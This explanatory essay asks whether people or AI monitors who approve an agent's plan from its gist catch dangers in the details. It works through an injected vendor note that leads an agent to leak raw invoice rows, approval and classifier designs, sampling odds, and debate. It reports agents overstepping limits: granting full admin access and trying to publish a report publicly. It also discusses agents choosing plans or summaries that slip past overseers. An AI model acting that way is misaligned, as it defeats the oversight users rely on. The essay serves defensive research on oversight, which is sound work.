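# Can Overseers Who Grasp Only a Plan's Gist Catch Dangers Hidden in Its Details?

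## What it means to judge a plan by its gist

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by using software tools to take actions such as sending email, editing files, running commands and filling in web forms. People who use agents mostly control them through approval. At some point the agent stops, and an *overseer*, either a person or a second AI system, decides whether its plan, next action or finished work is acceptable. Few overseers read everything, because the record of a long job can take hours to read and the job was handed over to save that time. Instead, they judge from a plan, a one-line request or a summary. This is safe to the extent that dangers are visible in what they read.

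### One invoice job at four levels

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and to send the external auditor "summary totals only". Partway through, the agent reads a vendor's note in which somebody has planted instructions (an indirect prompt injection, meaning text in a document or web page written so that an agent will take it as an order), and it copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user allows that tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, but sending the file would violate the user's instruction to share only summary totals.

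An overseer could review this job at any of four levels. The *plan* is the agent's statement of the steps it intends to take, made before it acts. For this job, it might be four lines long. The *trajectory* is the full record of the run: requests, actions with their exact arguments, and results.

| Level | What the overseer reads | Does the breach show? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reconcile the invoices, send the auditor summary totals only | No. The rule is here, and nothing has broken it yet |
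| Plan | Collect the invoices, match them to the ledger, write a report, send it to the auditor | No. "A report" fits totals and raw rows equally well |
| Pending action | Send report.csv to the auditor | No. Tool, recipient and file name all pass |
| Trajectory | The user's restriction, the vendor note, the copying of raw rows into report.csv, the request to send it | Yes, if the reader connects the copying, the sending and the restriction |

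The *gist* of a plan is its goal, its main steps and the reasons for them, as an overseer understands them without the details. The gist covers the top two rows. A *summary* is a shorter text, by any author, that stands in for a plan or a trajectory.

Even in the bottom row no single line gives the game away. An agent may have good reason to copy raw rows into a working file, and it has good reason to email the auditor. Hossain and colleagues argue that the two obvious approval screens therefore both fall short. A prompt with only the pending action lacks the evidence, while a complete log in time order contains the evidence and leaves the reader to work out which earlier steps bear on this one. (People do better with the log than with the bare prompt, going by the 80 who took part in their study.)

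A *local violation* is a breach of the user's rules (P) that can be identified from the proposed action and its arguments (a) alone. If the agent had tried to email a stranger, for example, the address would have been enough to reveal the breach. A *cumulative violation*, such as the one involving report.csv, can be identified only by also considering the earlier steps in the trajectory (τ). A prompt can therefore describe an action accurately, down to the last argument, and still not give the person reading it enough information to judge whether the action breaks the rules.

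A program can do some of this relating. The *monitor* that Hossain and colleagues built, meaning a system that reads the agent's record and flags violations, keeps an ancestry for every file. If the agent writes a new file z′ from inputs z₁ to zₖ, then

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ),

so the new file inherits the ancestry of everything that went into it, and report.csv carries the label "raw invoice rows" whatever its name. The rule is cautious on purpose. A file of honest totals also has raw rows among its ancestors, which means that ancestry alone can't separate the permitted report from the forbidden one, and the monitor has to consider how the agent derived the file as well. Where the record has gaps, the monitor returns "unknown" instead of passing the action.

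### The assumption, and the first arguments over it

The assumption under test is that an overseer who understands a plan's goal, its main steps and the reasons for them will notice if the plan is harmful.

Hardly anyone would claim that overseers who grasp only a plan's gist can always catch the dangers in its details, so it is more useful to ask how often they can and for which harms. This question covers only dangers that are present in the plan. Someone who approves a plan without monitoring how it is carried out also assumes that the agent will do what it proposed.

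The practical argument for judging a plan by its gist is that people have limited attention. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, note that one request to a coding agent, such as reorganising the code that handles logins, can set off dozens of approval prompts, one for each file write, command and outside call. A person who has to answer all of them will not think hard about each. A plan comes up for approval only once, and people seem to treat it differently. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of the prompts for single actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. These figures don't show which dangers people catch. Most single commands are harmless and deserve approval, as Anthropic acknowledges, and a developer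 can reject a plan simply because the design is ugly.

Ordinary delegation supports judging work by its gist only when there are other checks as well. A finance director signs off a reconciliation without adding up the columns again, and this works well enough for firms. But she also chose the accountant and has seen his earlier work, somebody audits a sample, and he could lose his job over bad work. An agent's plan may come with none of these safeguards.

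The best argument for the assumption is probably that when a harmful aim organises a whole plan, much of the danger is visible in the gist. An agent that set out to steal the invoice data would need somewhere to send it, a pretext for contacting that place, and perhaps a step to tidy up afterwards. These would have to appear among the main steps or be given a false reason, so an overseer who asks what each step is for has a decent chance of noticing one that doesn't serve the stated goal.

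Many harmful details are too small to appear in a gist. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. An automated check stopped it. With either role, the plan's goal, step and reason would have amounted to giving this person access to billing, and only the role's name would have shown the danger.

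One gist fits many detailed plans. If some are safe and others harmful, an overseer who has only the gist must treat them all alike. Being cleverer or more careful does not help, because the gist omits the fact that distinguishes the safe plans from the harmful ones. The only solution is to include that fact in the gist, which requires somebody to know beforehand which detail will matter.

A good plan may even make matters worse. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), a study of how developers review coding agents' plans, cites earlier work in which reading a plausible plan increased misplaced trust. It also cites work in which developers treated the plan as a proxy for what the agent would do and so put less effort into reviewing the code. If that is common, overseers who feel they understand a plan are more likely to stop checking its details.

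Much of the disagreement is about whether agents mostly produce harms that distort a whole plan or harms that fit inside one argument of one command.

### Three ways past an overseer

Suppose the raw rows do reach the auditor. The danger could have slipped past in any of these ways:

- Lost in the summary. The agent's detailed plan included attaching the raw rows, and the shortened version that the overseer saw had only "send the report".
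- Missed by the reader. The overseer had the log open, with the entry about raw rows in it, and approved the request anyway.
- Introduced in execution. The plan was clean in every detail when the overseer approved it, and the vendor note changed what the agent did afterwards.

Hossain and colleagues' example, as they tell it, follows the last pattern if the overseer approved a plan at the start. Classifying a real failure requires checking whether the danger was already in the detailed plan at approval and, if so, whether it was also in the text the overseer had to read. This is harder when the plan is vague. "Write a report" neither contains the breach nor excludes it. It seems fairest to count this as a failure of execution, since the agent made the choice after approval, though a more exact plan would have revealed that choice before approval.

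Distinguishing these cases matters because their remedies barely overlap. A fuller summary helps with dangers that a summary drops, but it doesn't help a tired reader, and the added length may well make things worse. Even a perfect reading of the plan can't protect against a *plan departure*, a difference between what the agent did and the plan that it stated or the overseer approved. Anthropic also describes a real case of this, in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode, in which an AI classifier reviews Claude's actions in place of the user, blocked the attempt. A plan written beforehand would probably not have mentioned this fallback, because Claude needed one only after the upload failed.

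Measuring any of this requires two numbers. The *unsafe approval rate* is the share of rule-breaking proposals that an overseer approves. An overseer can reduce it to zero by refusing everything, so Hossain and colleagues pair it with the share of legitimate proposals that people approve.

When violations are rare, overall accuracy is no substitute for separate approval rates for unsafe and legitimate requests. Suppose ten of 1,000 requests break the rules. An overseer who approves everything is right 99% of the time but stops no violations. One who stops eight of the ten violations and approves 940 of the 990 legitimate requests has an unsafe approval rate of 20% and a legitimate approval rate of about 95%. She also holds up 50 legitimate requests, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the eight violations would have caused.

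### Where current products rest on the assumption

Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 agent systems in use as of April 2026. Sixteen let users limit what the agent can reach, fifteen ask for approval while the agent works, and fourteen let users write policies. They found no system that used a language model to check each action against the user's intent, but that finding was out of date within weeks.

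The older design prompts the user to approve each action. In Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, the agent still does this by default for anything the user's rules don't already approve. The dialog shows the tool's name and input parameters, and Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* tells users to review those parameters carefully. Such a review can catch local violations, but it helps little with report.csv, where every parameter is fine. Users can also approve a command prefix, such as "npm run build", which covers the same command with other arguments. They have then approved a kind of action without reading the particulars of each one.

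Other companies are moving away from such prompts. Cursor, which makes another code editor with agents, deprecated its "Ask Every Time" setting in May 2026, according to Cursor's *Run Modes*, and a week later shipped an automatic reviewer as the recommended default. Anthropic now starts interactive Claude Code sessions in auto mode. It justifies the change partly with a test of 1,053 paid testers, each of whom met one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The result reflects very badly on human review of single commands, but Anthropic did not publish how often the testers or auto mode blocked harmless commands in that test, so the comparison is incomplete.

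In plan modes, the person judges at a higher level. In Claude Code, the agent reads files and runs exploratory commands, then writes a plan. In ordinary sessions, it cannot edit the source code until the user approves. The user can send the agent back to keep planning, approve the plan and review each edit by hand, or choose "Yes, and use auto mode". With the last option, the user has judged the gist and a classifier handles the details. Anthropic recommends auto mode for tasks where "you trust the general direction", which is close to a statement of the assumption. It also warns against using auto mode to replace review of sensitive operations.

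OpenAI's *Best practices* gives similar advice for its coding agent, Codex. It recommends planning first on complex tasks and lists watching Codex step by step as a common mistake. It also recommends running tests and reviewing the changes before accepting them, so the plan is not meant to be the only check. Google (2025) was blunter when it launched its Antigravity platform under the heading "Verify with Artifacts, not logs". It claimed that artifacts such as task lists, plans and screenshots let users verify an agent's logic "at a glance", without the tedium of scrolling through raw tool calls.

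The purest case of plan-level approval is a browser agent. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a classic side panel in which Claude proposes a plan that names the websites it will visit and the approach it will take. Once the user clicks "Approve plan", Claude acts on its own within those bounds, though it still asks before sensitive steps such as downloading a file. Anthropic states that Claude will not deviate from the plan without permission. The newer panel no longer uses a plan, and Claude either asks before each action or, by default, runs under an automatic safety review.

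Codex instead uses a *sandbox*, a set of technical limits on which files and networks the agent can touch. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that, under the usual preset, Codex reads and edits files and runs commands inside the working folder without asking, but requests approval to edit files outside it or use the network. The ChatGPT desktop app treats local actions the same way, according to OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions page. In the invoice job, the agent could therefore build report.csv from raw rows without anyone reviewing it, and a person would first be asked about sending it. A sandbox contains damage well, but it doesn't make a cumulative violation easier to see once the agent asks to cross the boundary.

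When an AI reviews actions at that boundary, a lot depends on what it gets to read, and the companies have chosen differently. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an optional reviewer that receives the exact request and a compact transcript, typically with the relevant tool calls and their outputs. It can look up missing context but rarely does. If the transcript left out the copying of the raw rows, a summary would again hide the danger, this time from an AI overseer. Cursor lets its classifier open files on the user's machine, so the classifier could in principle look inside report.csv.

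In its own requests to Anthropic's classifier, Claude Code includes the user's messages and most of the agent's actions but omits the results of those actions, so that hostile text in a file can't sway the classifier directly. Here the classifier would receive the words "summary totals only" and the command that wrote the file, but not the vendor's note. Whether it could detect the breach would depend on how plainly the command referred to raw rows. The classifier treats limits that users state in conversation, such as "summary totals only", as reasons to block. But it rereads them from the transcript at every check, and Anthropic cautions that a limit can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space. For a firm guarantee, the company tells users to write a deny rule.

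## When a check of the summary holds for the details, in theory

When Claude Code condenses a long conversation and leaves out a limit the user set, the summary could also have come from a conversation without that limit. All summarising blurs such differences to some degree, because there are more detailed plans than short summaries. Simple arithmetic gives the minimum error this causes for an overseer who sees only the summary.

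### The least error an overseer can make

Treat summarising as a function σ that takes a detailed plan d and returns a short text σ(d). All the plans with the same text form a group, whose members the overseer can't tell apart. Suppose a share q of the group is unsafe. Approving is then wrong for a share q of the plans, and rejecting is wrong for 1 − q. An overseer who leaves it to chance and approves with probability p is wrong at a rate of

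pq + (1 − p)(1 − q),

which lies between those two figures. Whatever she does, then,

error rate ≥ min(q, 1 − q).

Suppose 1,000 plans all shorten to "reconcile the invoices and send the auditor a report", and 20 of them would attach raw rows. If the overseer approves them all, she lets through 20 leaks. If she rejects them all, she loses 980 good plans. If she approves some and rejects others, she makes more than 20 mistakes on average.

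If a leak costs H and a good plan is worth G, approving everything costs 20H and rejecting everything costs 980G, so rejection pays only when H is more than 49 times G. For a report worth $50 to the user, the leak would have to do over $2,450 of damage. Leaking confidential supplier prices might well do that much, but a misnamed folder wouldn't. The threshold rises to 199 times G if one plan in 200 is unsafe, and falls to nine times G if one in ten is.

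Counting mistakes can hide a real improvement, though. Suppose the summary adds a line saying whether the agent had the raw invoice file open while it wrote the report. The file is open in 60 of the 1,000 plans, including 18 of the 20 unsafe ones. Most plans are safe whether or not the file is open, so the smallest possible number of mistakes is still 20. But if a leak is as bad as losing ten good plans, the overseer can now do better by rejecting the 60. She loses 42 good plans and lets two leaks through, which is equivalent to losing 62 good plans. Without the new line, her best option was to approve everything, which was equivalent to losing 200. A line about the report's length would probably not have helped her.

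The bound is no obstacle when q is zero. Every plan that fits the gist is then safe, so an overseer needs only the gist. This must be roughly true for a lot of routine work, but it is hard to know when it is true without reading the plans.

### Summaries that leave out no danger

A *sound summary* includes everything the detailed plan might do, so if a danger is absent from the summary, it is also absent from the plan. The idea comes from abstract interpretation, a theory used to check computer programs, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot set out in 1977. A program can run in too many ways to examine each one, so an analyser computes a coarser description that is certain to cover them all, and checks that description instead. Cousot (2008), in *Abstract Interpretation*, calls such a description, or abstraction, sound if no conclusion drawn from it is wrong about the real program.

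For plans, let γ(s) be the set of everything that the summary s allows to happen. Summarizing is sound if everything a plan d might do is in γ(σ(d)). If summarizing is sound and γ(s) contains nothing dangerous, then q is zero for every plan whose summary is s, and the overseer can approve any of these plans without reading it in full.

Suppose a plan pays a new supplier €480 and an old one €900. An analyser might summarise this as "pays the two suppliers between €480 and €900 each". If the user's rule is that no payment may exceed €1,000, the summary is enough to show that the plan complies. If the rule is that new suppliers get at most €500, the summary doesn't rule out paying the new supplier €900, so the check raises an alarm. The alarm is false, because the new supplier gets only €480, but the overseer has to open the details to find that out.

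No sound check can avoid false alarms for all programs. Cousot explains that any automatic tool must run forever, miss real errors or raise false alarms on some programs, because the questions it has to answer are undecidable (no procedure answers them correctly in every case). He adds that engineers have nevertheless built tools with very few false alarms, or none, for particular families of programs and properties. With agents too, it seems right to hope for a sound summary of one kind of effect in one kind of job.

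Ordinary plan summaries are not sound. "Sends the auditor a report" describes what normally happens, much as debugging tests only some of a program's possible runs, which is why Cousot counts debugging as unsound. A sound version would be "sends the auditor one file, which may contain raw invoice rows". This is only a few words longer, but the same warning would appear for most of the 980 good plans too, unless the summariser could follow how the agent built the file. The file ancestry that Hossain and colleagues' monitor keeps is a working example of a sound summary, and it too causes false alarms.

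A summary can also be sound for some properties of a plan and omit others. File ancestry covers where data went, so an agent could overpay a supplier without changing the ancestry. Soundness also has to come from the method that produces the summary. A careful paragraph written by a language model may happen to include every danger, but nothing guarantees that it will.

*Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) formalizes this idea for agents whose behaviour is described both at a high level and in detail. A sound abstraction requires, among other things, that the high-level description allow an action whenever the detailed description allows some way of carrying it out. The agent therefore cannot carry out a high-level action that the high-level description rules out, which is why the paper lists monitoring agents among the uses of such abstractions.

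### "Some way works" and "every way is safe"

Researchers in automated planning have studied half-specified plans for decades, mostly to find plans that succeed. A step such as "go to the airport" is a high-level action, and each way of carrying it out is a refinement. The university lecture slides *Planning and Acting in the Real World II* (Lascarides, 2020) give this step two refinements: drive to the long-term car park and take the shuttle, or pay cash for a taxi. A high-level plan counts as achieving its goal if at least one way of filling it in does so. This is a sensible standard for a planner because the agent can choose how to fill in the plan, and it will choose a way that works.

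An overseer usually needs more. If F(P) is the set of ways to fill in a plan P, then

- the planner asks whether *some* f in F(P) reaches the goal, and
- the overseer asks whether *every* f in F(P) is safe.

"Write a report and send it to the auditor" passes the planner's test but fails the overseer's. The planner's weaker test would be enough for an agent that knew all the user's rules and cared about following them, because such an agent would pick a safe refinement whenever there was one. People trust a good accountant in this way. That trust is hard to justify for an agent that may misjudge a cloud role or follow instructions in a vendor's note.

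Going through every refinement would defeat the purpose of planning at a high level, so Lascarides brackets the outcomes instead. Let Reach(s, h) be the set of states that a high-level action h can lead to from a state s. Then

Reach⁻(s, h) ⊆ Reach(s, h) ⊆ Reach⁺(s, h).

The smaller, "pessimistic" set is based only on effects that all the refinements share. The larger, "optimistic" set allows for every effect that any refinement could have. A planner drops an action if even the optimistic set doesn't contain the goal. An overseer can use the same set to check safety, because if it contains no harmful outcome, no refinement leads to one. The optimistic set is therefore the cautious choice for the overseer, and it amounts to a sound summary of outcomes.

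The check also gives false alarms. In the airport example, driving leaves the car at the airport, and taking the taxi leaves the traveller without cash. The optimistic set includes a trip that ends with both outcomes, which neither refinement produces. The check covers only the states in which the action ends, so it might miss an agent that made a folder public for ten minutes and then closed it again.

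Lascarides also gives an example in favour of judging by the gist. A traveller can know that driving to the car park and taking the shuttle will work without knowing the route to the car park. The gist is also enough to judge safety when the missing details don't affect whether the plan breaks a rule. But a passenger who has forbidden toll roads needs to know the route.

Clement and colleagues (2006), in *Threats on Summary Conditions*, define both tests for several planners whose plans might conflict. *CanAnyWay* holds if the plans succeed however the planners fill them in, and *MightSomeWay* holds if they could succeed in some way. In one example, three factory managers separately plan to produce a part, maintain the machines and move parts around. With no agreed order, MightSomeWay holds but CanAnyWay fails, because two managers could need the same machine or transport. Once the managers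 agree on two ordering constraints, CanAnyWay also holds, and they can leave every other detail open.

An overseer can do something similar with an AI agent. She can add a condition to the plan that rules out the harmful ways of carrying it out, such as "build the report only from the totals sheet", instead of reading every detail. She then depends on something to enforce the condition.

The stricter test is easier to compute. With n plans and c conditions in each summary, it takes on the order of n²c² comparisons, or about 40,000 for ten plans with twenty conditions each. Deciding exactly whether *some* way exists can require searching exponentially many schedules. The stricter test works only because each summary records both what a plan must do and what it may do. Clement and Durfee had already argued in *Theory for Coordinating Concurrent Hierarchical Planning Agents Using Summary Information*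 that planners without this information at the abstract level make poor decisions and then have to backtrack.

These "may" entries are vaguer than they could be. In *Summary Conditions* (Clement and colleagues, 2006), one manager's plan needs a particular machine however he carries it out, yet the summary lists the machine as something he may need. The method builds each summary from the summaries one level down, which don't record which conditions occur together. Tracking that would take about as much computation as solving the planning problem. The error is on the safe side if the overseer treats "may" as a warning, but she will probably stop doing so if most entries are "may".

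Even the planner's weaker test can mislead. In *The Downward Refinement Property*, Bacchus and Yang (1991) study a desirable guarantee that, if a problem has a detailed solution, a planner can turn *any* abstract solution into a detailed one without changing the abstract plan. Their later paper, *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, calls this a strong requirement that is not often met in practice. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011) likewise says one can rarely guarantee it in actual planning domains.

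The trouble comes from how planners make abstract plans. The early planner ABSTRIPS ignored some of each action's preconditions, solved the easier problem, and then tried to insert steps to satisfy the ignored preconditions, which was sometimes impossible. In Bacchus and Yang's model, the planner can refine each plan to the next level with probability p. If p is 0.8, one line of refinements succeeds through three levels only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

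An agent with an approved plan can run into the same trouble partway through the job. It then has to submit a new plan or improvise, and the approval doesn't cover what it improvises. Claude improvised in this way when an upload failed and it turned to a public code-sharing site.

### Which rules survive the filling-in of detail

Suppose the overseer has confirmed that every course of events the plan permits is safe. For a large class of rules, the plan then stays safe as the agent fills in the details. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) shows the limits of that class.

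They represent a system by the set T of all its possible runs. A rule such as "no writing to the network after reading a file" divides individual runs into those it permits and those it forbids. If P is the set of permitted runs, the system obeys the rule when T ⊆ P. Filling in a plan means settling choices that the plan left open, which removes runs from T and adds none. For the filled-in system T′,

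T′ ⊆ T ⊆ P,

so it obeys the rule too. The network rule is a *safety property*: it forbids an event that an observer can detect in finite time and that nothing later can put right. Detecting a breach of this one means relating two steps that may lie far apart, which makes it a cumulative violation, and the proof covers it all the same.

Filling in a choice that the summary leaves open can also break confidentiality. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit h, with the choice left open. The possible outputs are the same whatever h is, so the system satisfies a rule that its possible outputs must not depend on the secret. If somebody then makes the system always output h, each output reveals the secret, even though every run of the new system was a possible run of the old one.

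An office agent could leak a secret through form letters. Suppose its plan is to answer each supplier's enquiry with standard letter A or standard letter B, at its discretion. Both letters are harmless, and the overseer approves. In the detailed version, the agent sends A when the firm is short of cash and B otherwise, so any supplier who works out the pattern can tell whether the firm is short of cash. The overseer could open one letter, or check the whole record of one job against a list of forbidden acts, and find nothing wrong. To detect the leak, she would have to compare jobs or find the rule by which the agent chooses letters.

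Clarkson and Schneider call a rule about the whole set of runs a hyperproperty. Filling in detail is safe for exactly the hyperproperties that are *subset-closed*, meaning that if a set of runs satisfies the rule, so does every subset of it. Some confidentiality rules are subset-closed, including observational determinism, which requires runs that start out looking the same to an outsider to go on looking the same. The agent then has no choice, visible to the outsider, that a secret could influence. For the letters, the overseer would require the plan either to specify which letter goes out or to base the choice on facts the supplier already knows.

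Software developers have the same problem with compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions a machine can run. Namjoshi and Tabajara (2019), in *Witnessing Secure Compilation*, point out that standard optimisations preserve a program's input and output behaviour but can weaken its security. (For instance, a compiler may delete an instruction that wipes a password from memory because the program never reads that memory again.) They propose checking each translation against a "security witness" that the compiler can generate as it works. Mantel (2001) instead proposes a set of refinement operators (permitted ways of adding detail) and proves that they preserve information-flow properties. A plan in plain English has neither a security witness nor a set of refinement operators with such a proof.

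The result for safety properties also has two conditions. The agent must only fill in its plan, because the proof doesn't cover an agent that departs from the plan and so adds a run that was never in T. The plan must also be specific enough for the rule to apply. "Prepare the report" includes nothing about files or networks, so nobody can tell from it whether the agent will read from one and then write to the other.

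### Opening a few steps at random

Without a sound summary, an overseer can still open some of the details and hope to come across the bad one. Suppose a job has 200 steps and she reads 20, chosen at random. If a single step is bad, she finds it 10% of the time. If the danger consists of two steps that look harmless separately, such as copying the raw rows and sending the file, the chance that she reads both is

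(20/200) × (19/199) ≈ 0.0095,

or about 1%. Reading more helps slowly.

| Steps read, of 200 | Finds a single bad step | Finds both halves of a two-step danger |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 25% | 6% |
| 100 | 50% | 25% |
| 142 | 71% | 50% |
| 180 | 90% | 81% |

An approval prompt improves these odds somewhat. If the agent has to stop before it sends the file, the overseer already sees one half of the danger, and her chance of finding the other half by checking 20 random steps is back to about 10%.

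Random checks are far better at catching a fault that recurs often. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses a flaw that let the system scoring a model's work also read the model's private reasoning in 8% of the environments, or practice tasks, that Anthropic used to train it. Redwood Research estimates that an audit of 100 random samples would likely have caught this if the auditor knew what to look for. The chance that 100 samples all miss a flaw with a frequency of 8% is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about one in 4,000. If a flaw occurs once in 10,000 cases, the same audit would catch it about 1% of the time.

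The difference matters for agents that do the same job repeatedly. If an agent makes the same single-step mistake in every job, an overseer who reads a random tenth of the steps each time has a 90% chance of finding it within 22 jobs. By then the harm may have happened 22 times, which is acceptable if the mistake is misfiling a document but not if it is deleting a customer database.

An overseer can also choose which details to inspect. Steps that change permissions or send data out deserve more attention than steps that read a file. Debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, is one proposed way to find the detail most worth inspecting.

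### When the agent picks the plan and writes the summary

The calculations so far assume that plans are drawn from a fixed pool. In practice, the agent chooses the plan and often writes the summary too. Contributors to the AI Alignment Forum and related sites have argued for years about how much this matters.

One argument concerns selection. An agent could search through possible plans for one that serves a harmful aim and also looks good to the overseer, then submit it with a normal-sounding explanation. Her approval would be very weak evidence that the plan is safe, because the agent looked for a plan she would approve. Something like this can happen even if the agent isn't hostile, when a shortcut she can't see improves something she can see, such as speed.

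The 1,000 invoice plans show how strong the effect could be. Suppose the 20 unsafe plans are all quicker than the safe ones, because copying raw rows saves the work of totalling them. An agent that drafts one plan at random submits an unsafe one 2% of the time. If it drafts ten and submits the quickest, that rises to about 18%, and with fifty drafts to about 64%. The summary is the same in every case. With one draft, rejecting the plan is the better choice only if a leak does more than 49 times as much harm as a good plan does good. With fifty, the harm only has to exceed about half the benefit of a good plan. So the q in the error bound has to be the share of unsafe plans among those the agent *submits*, and an overseer may not know how many plans the agent drafted.

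But the example assumes that unsafe plans are quicker than safe ones. If they are only as quick, the share of submitted plans that are unsafe stays at 2% however many drafts the agent makes. If they are slower, more searching makes the submitted plans safer. A participant in one forum discussion similarly argued that the problem depends on a trade-off between what people specify and what they leave unspecified. Such trade-offs are probably common, since people and programs take shortcuts to save something, but their size has to be measured.

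The usual remedy on the forums is to search less, because an agent that considers few plans is unlikely to find a rare one that looks good but is terrible. Some object, correctly, that a weaker search doesn't improve a plan in the respects that nobody checks, but searching less would still bring the invoice agent from 64% back to 2%.

Others expected training to remove the problem. An agent that puts slightly less weight on its harmful aim and slightly more on approval will win approval more often, so training on approval should favour it. The reply was that training doesn't reliably find the best possible agent. Training hard on approval also rewards an agent for exploiting the overseer's mistakes.

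The argument from salience begins with the fact that a summary must leave things out. Suppose an AI plans ten thousand small changes, each harmless by itself, that together cause a catastrophe. Nobody can read ten thousand predictions, so the AI has to report the ones that matter to people. According to the argument, an AI that can tell which ones matter already has the understanding that the overseer was supposed to provide.

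Somebody replied with the example of a waitress who mentions that the ice cream contains peanuts. She doesn't know whether the customer is allergic, but she only has to realise that the peanuts might matter, because the customer can judge whether they do. The person who had made the argument admitted having no valid response for the moment.

The waitress example does refute the strong version of the claim, that choosing what to report takes the full understanding that oversight needs. But her job is easy, because everyone knows about peanut allergies and the dish has few ingredients. If an AI flagged everything that might matter among ten thousand changes, the list would again be too long to read, and if the harm came only from a combination of changes, no single change would deserve a flag. It seems that an agent needs a rough idea of what people care about, and that the rougher the idea,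 the longer its summaries have to be. Even an agent that knows what matters might not report it. It could leave out the raw rows precisely because it knows the user would object to them.

johnswentworth (2022), in *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think*, raises a different difficulty. Someone who reads an AI's reasoning finds only what the AI considered. In the discussion below the post, johnswentworth compares this to building a dam. The builder floods a forest where bears live and gives them no thought, so a bear that could read the builder's mind would find no plot against bears.

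This bears directly on monitoring a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out on the way to an answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) see an opportunity to check that reasoning for intent to misbehave, but acknowledge that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. If the AI never considered the harm, its reasoning contains no intent for a monitor to detect.

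The commenter Buck suggested asking the AI whether people will be happy with the outcome of its proposed action. A question can prompt an AI to consider something it had ignored, so the "100%" in the title applies at most to an overseer who only reads. In reply, johnswentworth argued that nobody knows how to train an AI to turn such a question into a query to its own knowledge. The question also fails to catch effects that people would hate if they noticed them, and overseers less capable than the planner won't know which narrower questions to ask.

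Buck also thought that a model which is dangerous and still does well in training *must* be thinking about deception, since people judge its answers. Others added that people, unlike bears, can shut down a project that threatens them, so an AI that ignored them would be likely to fail. *Deep Deceptiveness*, a forum essay, argues that deceptiveness is not a simple property of thoughts, which is a reason to doubt that a monitor could rely on finding deceptive thoughts.

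For the agents in use today, whether checking the summary is enough depends largely on where the harm would appear. When Claude chose an administrator role for someone who needed to read billing data, it may never have considered what else the role allowed, in which case its reasoning would have shown no sign of the problem. A program that lists every permission an action grants would still have caught it, because the list depends on what the action does, not on what the agent had in mind. Sound summaries are therefore an answer to johnswentworth's argument where a program can enumerate the effects, as it can for much of what happens inside a computer system, but not where it can't, as with a dam.

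For effects in the world, one commenter proposed training a model to write critiques of a proposed action, and rewarding it when people who have read the critique are unhappy with the expected outcome. This would reward the model for finding consequences that the planner ignored. As the commenter recognised, it would also reward the model for talking people out of good plans, and somebody would have to judge whether the critique was fair.

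## Debate and AI critics in theory and in trials

Debate helps an overseer judge whether a critique is fair, because another AI answers it in front of her. It is one of the main proposals in *scalable oversight*, the search for ways to judge an AI's actions when it is very capable or does too much for anyone to check.

### Understanding by the hour

The forum essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that the more central case for scalable oversight is an action that a person would understand if she spent long enough on it, when that much time isn't available. People often picture the problem instead as one of actions too subtle for any human to understand. A company can't spend its whole budget checking one action, so it has to set a much smaller budget for each, which limits how subtle a harm its reviewers can detect. Understanding is then a matter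 of degree, and a good oversight method helps reviewers understand more per hour.

Suppose a reviewer has eight hours for 960 actions. At 30 seconds each, she can notice that an email is going to a stranger, but she can't trace where report.csv came from. If something could reliably pick out the ten actions that matter, she would have 48 minutes for each.

A commenter on the essay asked what it could mean to understand a single action, since a left turn by an AI solving a maze has no meaning apart from the whole route. The reply was that most work divides into steps that each have a specific aim. If an AI submits a change to a program, a reviewer can learn what the change is for, which parts of the program it affects and what the tests cover. She can then judge how good the change is, and whether it adds a security hole, without knowing what the best change would have been. For the maze,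 it is probably enough to check where the AI ends up and how long it takes, since nobody cares about the individual turns.

The objection is stronger for agents than the maze suggests, because a reviewer can't detect a violation that builds up over several steps by examining one step more closely. But she doesn't need the whole plan either, only the part that matters, and the difficulty is finding it. If she is reviewing the step that copies raw rows into report.csv, the one other fact she needs is that the file is going to the auditor.

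### How a debate narrows to one step

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game for two AIs and a human judge. Both AIs receive a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge picks the AI that gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each AI for winning. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

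"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The possible arguments about the two places form a huge tree of points and counterpoints, but the debate follows a single branch. If both sides always choose their best move, the result on that branch is evidence about the whole tree.

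The same method can search a plan. Suppose an agent has a 16-step plan for moving a firm's files to new cloud storage. Step 11 makes the payroll folder readable by anyone with the link, even though the user has said payroll must stay private. Alice defends the plan and Bob attacks it, while the overseer has read only the gist.

| Move | Alice vouches for | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steps 1–8 and steps 9–16 | Steps 9–16 |
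| 2 | Steps 9–12 and steps 13–16 | Steps 9–12 |
| 3 | Steps 9–10 and steps 11–12 | Steps 11–12 |
| 4 | Step 11 and step 12 | Step 11 |

The overseer now reads step 11 with its exact arguments and sees the problem. Each move halves the number of steps left, so 16 steps take four moves, 1,024 take ten and a million take about 20. If she had opened one step at random, she would have had a 1 in 16 chance of finding the bad one.

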